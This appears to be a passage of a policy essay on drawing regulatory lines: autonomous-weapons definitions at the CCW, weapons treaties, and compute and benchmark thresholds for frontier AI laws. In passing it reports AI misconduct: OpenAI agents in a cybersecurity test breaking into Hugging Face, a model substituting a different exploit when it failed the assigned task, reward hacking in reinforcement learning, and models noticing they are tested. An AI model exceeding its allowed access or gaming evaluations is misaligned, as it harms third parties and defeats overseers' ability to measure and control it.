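Each delegation had a few weapons that it wanted the definition to include or exclude, and it rejected any wording that did otherwise. Nobody seriously disputed the two clear cases, a missile fired at a chosen tank and a munition sent to hunt for any tank. The delegations disagreed about the weapons that fell between these two.

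On 4 September the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, and gave another example, "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system remains covered. This is nearly the understanding Pakistan had asked the chair to record.

The explanation deals well with Pakistan's munition. It also seems to keep the warship's gun inside the characterization, although Norway had named such guns among the weapons that some states wanted to leave out. The gun picks its targets from whatever resembles an incoming missile. Czechia, which had asked the group not to cover such defensive systems automatically, will have to rely on later exclusions.

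Like every exemplar, the chair's example also doesn't show which of its features matter. The formation may scatter, other vehicles may join it, or the munition may arrive two days after personnel identified the formation. The understandings that the chair read out mention neither time nor place, so they don't answer Brazil. The CCW has no court to decide such cases, so each army will have to judge for itself whether its target is enough like the formation.

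### Lethal weapons that do not kill

The talks have had "lethal" in their name from the start, but the law of war does not define the word. Austria thought it unnecessary because that law also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage. The opening sentence of the December text used "lethal" only in the name of the weapons. Sub-paragraph B added that a system remains covered even when people use it only to injure someone or destroy an object.

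In August, Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention "causing death to a person". The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". Panama asked whether the definition would then exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's leg. Norway and Pakistan pointed out that if the definition depended on the outcome, nobody could classify a weapon until it had fired. Brazil offered "physical force" as a compromise.

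On the chair's understanding, "is capable of" also applies to the adopted phrase "in a way that results in loss of life", so a weapon counts if it could kill, whether or not it does so in a particular use. Read this way, the phrase excludes few weapons, because almost anything that explodes can kill. But the phrase can also be read as the outcome test that Norway had rejected. A government that wants a narrower scope can still quote the paragraph's wording, and may give it more weight than the chair's explanation.

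### Agreement on a text

Sub-paragraph C leaves the characterization open to future understandings. The December version allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and by August the draft allowed for adding types too. The group would probably not have reached consensus without this clause, because states that found the wording too broad could hope to exclude their weapons later, and states that found it too narrow could hope to widen it. But the group decides by consensus, so any state content with the present scope can block a change.

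Norway openly described the relation between the two sentences on targets as "constructive ambiguity". In an EJIL: Talk! post subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", Sari argues that the questions the paragraph leaves open are likely to return in any negotiation. The evidence mostly supports this. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no legal obligations, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

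The group reached agreement partly by deleting disputed text. The December text said that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair dropped the corresponding paragraph in the final week, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing duties (United Nations transcript, 3 September). Human Rights Watch thought that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

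The consensus was still useful. The group had rejected the tests of purpose and function on the record, and governments with positions as different as Russia's and Austria's had accepted a text that describes autonomy by what a system can do. Since 2017, the disagreement has narrowed from whether there was anything to describe to the wording of a few phrases.

The CCW's Review Conference took up the report in November 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the conference decides by consensus. The members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador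 presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

Whether the text is binding also affects its wording. Governments can accept a vague line in a non-binding document, but if the text becomes a treaty, each will want to know exactly which of its weapons are covered.

### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

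Two finished treaties draw more definite lines. One is the protocol on blinding lasers, which the CCW's members adopted in October 1995, before armies had deployed such weapons on any scale. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the unaided eye, whether this is their only combat function or one of several. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves the victim's vision with both eyes worse than 20/200 on the standard eye chart. The protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of using lasers for other legitimate purposes, such as disabling an enemy's optical equipment.

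The protocol on blinding lasers uses the kind of test that the group rejected in 2026. The test worked better for lasers because permanently blinding soldiers is a distinctive aim that few armies wanted to defend. The words "one of their combat functions" also close the gap that "primarily" leaves in the incendiary protocol.

Later lasers have shown how narrow the protocol's ban is. Soldiers have used dazzlers, which produce a temporary glare, to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. A dazzler can injure the eye at short range, but its makers did not design it to blind anyone permanently. Armies also have powerful lasers for shooting down drones, and these can damage the eyes of people nearby. The protocol's wording clearly excludes both kinds of laser, so the ban covers no more weapons than before, even though more lasers can now blind people.

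A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller bombs. Some of these fail to explode on landing and kill civilians later. The CCW's members could not agree to ban cluster munitions, so a group of states led by Norway negotiated elsewhere and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in 2008. The drafters could write a more precise definition because they did not need the consent of the United States, Russia and China, which have not joined.

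Article 2 starts with function and weight. It covers a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions" that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that release only smoke or flares, munitions for electronic effects, and munitions that work exclusively in air defence. It also leaves out any munition that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
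- each of them weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell passes the test of having fewer than ten submunitions. It releases two, which use sensors to search the ground for a vehicle as they descend. The American CBU-105 bomb also has warheads that seek out vehicles, but it fails because it releases ten submunitions, with four warheads each. A manufacturer can check this on a data sheet, without having to judge whether a group of targets is specific enough.

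The third condition treats a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. The drafters included it in 2008 because a warhead that looks for a vehicle is less likely to leave unexploded bombs in a village. In 2026, under paragraph 25, the same ability makes a weapon autonomous. The SMArt 155 therefore appears to fall within the characterization if a gunner chooses only an area and lets the shell find whatever tanks are there.

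Small drones are now making Article 2 harder to apply as well. A missile that released a dozen explosive drones of three kilograms each would fit the opening words, even if a human pilot steered every drone to its target. The convention's parallel rule for bomblets that fall from a dispenser fixed to an aircraft excludes anything self-propelled, so the same drones launched from a rack under a large reusable drone would seem not to be covered. The limits on number and weight are as clear as they were in 2008, but "disperse or release" describes objects that fall, and these drones can fly on under their own power.

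Difficult cases for the blinding-laser protocol and the cluster munitions convention arose years after adoption, but paragraph 25 had them from the start, because loitering munitions were already in use while delegates argued over the phrase "specific group of targets". When the experts resume work in 2027, they will have more such weapons to test the phrase on, and they will again need every state's consent to change it.

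## Thresholds set in training compute

The cluster munitions convention uses the number and weight of submunitions as criteria. Legislators who want to single out the most powerful AI models have mostly used the number of operations it took to train them. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

### Counting the operations

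A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer makes the model predict each token and then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, to improve the prediction. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. So, roughly:

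training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 FLOP. An engineer can check this figure against the hardware. If 25,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and spend 40 percent of that capacity on useful work, together they do 10^19 useful operations a second. They would reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

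The formula covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at each task, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and learns from the rewards they earn. The EU and California both count this stage. A recital of the AI Act includes all methods intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's definition, reproduced by the legal publisher Counsel Stack, explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

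The number of operations counted also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips can work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster to process. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A developer who trains in 8-bit could therefore exceed a legal threshold that a rival training in 16-bit, with the same chips and schedule, would not.

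### What crossing each line triggers

| Law | Line | Main consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's guidelines interpret it | more than 10^23, and able to generate text, speech, images or video | technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 | tests for systemic risk, measures to reduce it, incident reports, cybersecurity |
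| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | a public report on each new frontier model, incident reports; a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | more than 10^26 | a published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | at least 10^26, plus further criteria | risk assessment and reduction throughout the system's life, monitoring for incidents |

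Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic-risk model is one with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 direct developers to support this argument with evidence of what the model can do, such as test results. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for another assessment.

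The 10^23 FLOP threshold is weaker still, because the guidelines treat it only as an indication that a model can probably perform the "wide range of distinct tasks" that the Act requires. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not qualify. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as the provider of a new one when the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

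SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained or begun training a frontier model, so its duties can start before anyone knows what the model can do. A startup that lightly adapts a large open model is not covered, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

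The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bring back the 10^26 threshold in its definition of a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and no later action. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington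 block unsafe models* (2026).

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has proposed a lower threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October, a draft bill by the company with the same compute threshold was circulating in Congress. The technology investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That objection would be fair if 10^25 were the only test, but it is weaker if the company-size test from the June framework also applies, since few startups earn or spend that much.

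### The case for a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers have to plan their compute before training starts, because they must reserve the chips and pay for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating models by their capabilities and risks would be more direct, but points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

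*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the fuller case for these thresholds. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and more capable models have more potential for harm. Compute is a quantity, so two people can agree on it, and outsiders can check it against a company's chips and cloud bills. It is hard to hide or fake, because a developer who wants a stronger model has an incentive to use more of it. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and to base a developer's obligations on the results of that closer look.

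*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the same advice more bluntly. It calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute may justify extra scrutiny and some precautions, but not a high-stakes decision such as whether to allow a release.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the main case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models regularly overtake much larger ones from a year or so earlier. Better data, longer reasoning when the model is used and training on another model's outputs all improve ability without adding much training compute. Hooker also objected that governments had picked 10^25 and 10^26 operations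 without showing that anything in particular changes at those levels. If governments must use compute, Hooker recommended replacing the fixed number with a moving one, such as a percentile of the models released each year, and combining it with other measures of risk. Wang and colleagues also think regulators like compute and model size because they are easy to define and measure, although neither corresponds to any particular harm.

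Heim and Koessler could accept much of this, because a filter doesn't have to be accurate. If it picks out a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model never gets a closer look. A filter can therefore be over-inclusive but not very under-inclusive, and the changes Hooker listed mostly make it under-inclusive.

The claim that compute thresholds catch few firms is also dated. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold EU legislators agreed on that December. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty such models.

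### Better algorithms

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the rate at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6).

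An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, which is still above the EU's line, and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which is well below it. In just under four years it would need less than 10^23, so a model with that ability might not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. Nobody knows whether the rate will stay constant for that long. At the same rate, Anthropic's proposal to move the American line from 10^26 to 10^25 would make up for about 15 months of progress.

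Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ partly because people measure different things. One LessWrong post is titled *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, meaning that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold in a year. A commenter objected that some models in the comparison, such as Grok 3 and Llama, had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient training. The commenter argued that they were therefore easy to match with less compute, and that excluding them would bring the estimate close to earlier ones. The commenter would report separate rates for catching up with inefficient models and with models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

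The second of these matters more to a regulator, because the models that need watching are usually the efficient ones. Either way, a follower has an advantage over the first developer because it knows the ability is possible and often knows roughly how to get it.

### Reinforcement learning, thinking time and distillation

Reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities a lot per operation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies shifted compute to improving models they had already pretrained, and for a time got comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI's models show that a larger model can be less capable than a smaller one. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at 0.904, and o3 is only slightly lower at 0.902. On Anthropic's version of an index that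 merges many tests into one scale, the three models score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a much larger model with a clearly lower loss of 0.876, scores 137. These figures come from Anthropic's analysis, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A filter based on pretraining alone would stop GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores higher.

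Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California and the EU do, only partly solves this, because each operation counts the same whether it comes from a productive or an unproductive stage of training.

Models also use compute when they answer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and more steps often produce better answers to hard questions. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^17 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A user who pays for a thousand such attempts and keeps the best has used 2 × 10^20 operations, about one part in 500,000 of a training run of 10^26. None of this counts towards the EU's threshold, which covers compute only up to deployment, or towards California's, which covers only training. The same model can therefore be below the threshold and have quite different abilities depending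 on how much compute its users run it with.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions by its reasoning model R1, to train several smaller open models. The version with 32 billion parameters did about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding tests. The formula gives about 2 × 10^21 operations for training 32 billion parameters on ten billion tokens, or a fifty-thousandth of 10^26. Distillation also stays far below the EU's one-third rule for modifications, unless the starting model is tiny. The EU counts the computation that generates the synthetic data, but that is modest too for a small model.

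New York's legislature saw this problem. The bill it passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. After negotiations with the governor, the final definitions followed California's, which have no such clause.

### Most of 2026's Claude models used less than 10^26

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less compute to train than the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any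 single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 can miss some strong models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. McCandlish added that a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

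The disclosure covers only "most" models, so, as Nesov points out, the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. In that case Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, and its largest models would still be frontier models, but its other 2026 releases would not be. According to backslashN, who cites a clarification by McCandlish, the total includes reinforcement learning, so the low figure doesn't come from leaving out that stage.

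Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of a developer's compute goes into experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. A law that counts one training run at a time misses the experiments, which produce the better algorithms. This is a reason to look at the developer's spending as well as the model, as Anthropic's June framework does.

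Kaplan was mainly answering a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made in November. Pachocki suggested that the laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that none cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Loss has an advantage over compute here because it measures the result of training, so a model trained efficiently with few operations can still reach the limit. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

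Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. One problem is the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5. Another is that customers don't pay for a low loss, so a laboratory could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends the training run. A compute threshold is harder to cheat in this way, but a developer can get under it legitimately by finding a more efficient method, which is worth having anyway.

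The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to train smaller models harder with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. One flawed reward among thousands can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan cited automated audits of four models that went through similar later training, scored so that lower means less misconduct. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. A threshold on total training compute does not have this side effect, since moving operations between stages leaves the total unchanged.

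Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also assess the finished model's capabilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Training compute isn't among these measures. Independent evaluators with access similar to employees' would test unreleased models, and a developer might wait some days before using a new model for AI research.

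### When the United States counted operations in computers

American export law had a similar problem with supercomputers. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of computers according to their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the rules of January 1996, an exporter selling to a country such as China, Russia or India needed a licence for machines above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, and above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian.

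Ordinary computers soon caught up with the limits. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton had already announced higher limits that July, but a 1997 law required the government to report to Congress and wait six months before changing the level at which exporters had to notify it of a sale. The government raised the limits for these countries twice in 2000 and again in 2001. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

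The unit was also becoming inadequate. In its December 2000 report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, gave as one reason that a buyer could link many machines below the limit into one powerful cluster. In 2006 the government replaced the measure with "adjusted peak performance", which adds up the 64-bit arithmetic speeds of a machine's processors, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors, a type common in supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others. The government has since had to raise the limits in the new unit too.

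A government can keep using a numerical threshold for decades if it is willing to keep changing the number and, occasionally, the unit. The supercomputer limits only ever had to rise, because faster chips made them cover too many machines, but there are arguments for moving training compute thresholds in both directions. Cheaper chips let more companies cross 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms let smaller training runs produce the same abilities, which is a reason to lower it.

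Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The EU's systemic-risk category instead refers to the most advanced models of the day, so its threshold should rise with them, as Hooker's percentile would. For the first case, Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which multiplies the actual operations by an estimate of how much more efficient training has become since some reference date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10^25 operations two years after that date would equal 3.6 × 10^26 on the original scale. But regulators would have to choose between estimates as far apart as sixfold and sixtyfold, which removes much of the certainty that made compute attractive.

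### Who can change the number

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission drafts the change, and Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for an extension. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. It can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII.

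California's clause is weaker because only the legislature can change the state's definitions of a frontier model and frontier developer. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review those definitions every year and recommend changes. If a recommendation took a year to become law, the compute needed for a given ability could fall to a sixth of its level in that time.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department adjust the act's thresholds by rule. South Korea sets its threshold in an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without a new statute. Anthropic's framework calls for an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

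An agency that can change a threshold quickly can also change it for bad reasons, and a company planning a months-long training run needs to know which threshold will apply when it ends. The legislators who wrote the six-month wait for computer exports did not trust the executive to loosen the limits on its own. When those limits were too strict, the wait did limited damage because it only made some desktop computers ship late. With training compute, models that the law was meant to cover would already be in use during a similar wait.

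## Thresholds set in test scores

Training compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do. A regulator could measure this more directly by testing models on a set of tasks, then apply the law to every model that scores above a chosen figure. The AI Act already allows the European Commission to supplement the Act's compute threshold with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

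A threshold set in test scores needs more than a list of questions and a pass mark. One example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits each answer as a short computer program and scores one point or nothing. It can run code while it works, and it must finish within a million tokens. A smaller token allowance would probably lower the model's score. A law would have to fix these conditions and the number of attempts, or leave them to whoever runs the test.

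### One scale for many tests

A single test covers few skills and is useful only for a while. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, the same one that the loan regression uses:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On a test with D = 150 and α = 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12 percent, one at 160 would score 88 percent, and one at 170 would score 98 percent. Another ten points of capability would add less than two percentage points, so the test hardly separates the strongest models.

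Nobody can observe C or D, so Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It works out which tests are harder from models that have taken several of them, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index like this can outlast any of its tests because harder ones can be added. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, which sets out the method, acknowledges that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it mainly for simplicity. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Epoch AI also warns that a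 highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A threshold on the index could therefore miss a model that was dangerous in only one way.

Epoch AI also refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score may shift slightly even if its own results haven't changed. If a refit moved GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 168, a legal threshold of 167 would start to cover it.

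### Thresholds in words

Several large AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities in words and set out what the company will do when a model has them. Tests only provide evidence of whether a model has these capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways to gather this evidence besides comparing the model with earlier ones. Testers can ask experts which skill would-be attackers usually lack, then check whether the model supplies it. They can also have novices work through a harmless simulation of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare the results.

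Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. As a precaution, OpenAI isolated the test environments, monitored everything the model did as an agent and paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

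Three and a half weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and explained why in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, but OpenAI distrusted the result. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

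No score determined whether success against a browser and an operating system showed an ability to break into "many" critical systems. Somebody at OpenAI had to judge that it did, much as Hart's park keeper has to judge whether a new thing is enough like a car.

OpenAI comes closer to a numerical threshold for biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it runs four tests of troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores.

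| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four, one of them only after the correction for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Because the definition of High concerns novices but the score thresholds come from experts, a model that answers questions better than most virologists may still not enable a beginner to do the work. OpenAI acknowledges further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

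A threshold stated in words can stay the same when the tests change. OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests because models had outgrown them, and it replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology. But a company can also rewrite the words. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic said it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the May 2026 update to "better track the threat model of concern".

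Thresholds also differ in what they trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic commits to specific protections, including filters, access controls and security, at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At the threshold for automated research, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published roadmap.

### How quickly a test wears out

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2 percent of it. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve its hardest problems for several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

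In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) writes that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. That took fourteen months. A legislator who had set a threshold of 50 percent in 2025, expecting it to matter in the 2030s, would have been wrong before most laws could take effect.

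FrontierMath itself also changed in the meantime. OpenAI noticed more errors in the problems than expected, and Epoch AI checked every problem with two AI models and then with mathematicians. The June 2026 version addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven. A company scoring just under a legal threshold would have had good reason to contest its score.

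Scores on FrontierMath rose unusually fast, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks generally saturate within one to three years. Errors in a test can also cap its scores. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, contain mistakes. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 93 percent, so a legal threshold of 95 percent would cover only models that had learned some of the test's wrong answers.

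The research group METR measures how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete, a measure less likely to hit a ceiling. In early 2026, it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, describes a trade-off in choosing a benchmark's questions. A thousand questions of similar difficulty distinguish well between models whose ability is near that difficulty, but not between others. If the questions range from easy to hard, they cover more models but measure each one less precisely. A regulator who needs only one cut-off should prefer questions close to it in difficulty, but would then have to know in advance how difficult the dangerous task is.

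Saturation is less of a problem if the law targets a fixed danger, because a model that passes the test stays over the threshold however many others also pass. But the test is only a proxy for that danger, and once nearly every model passes, the score no longer helps identify the ones that could help an attacker. If the law is meant to single out the most advanced models, a saturated test is useless, because there is no higher score at which to set the threshold.

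### Best performance and reliable performance

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several strong models had answered incorrectly, and only families whose original question at least three of four people had answered correctly.

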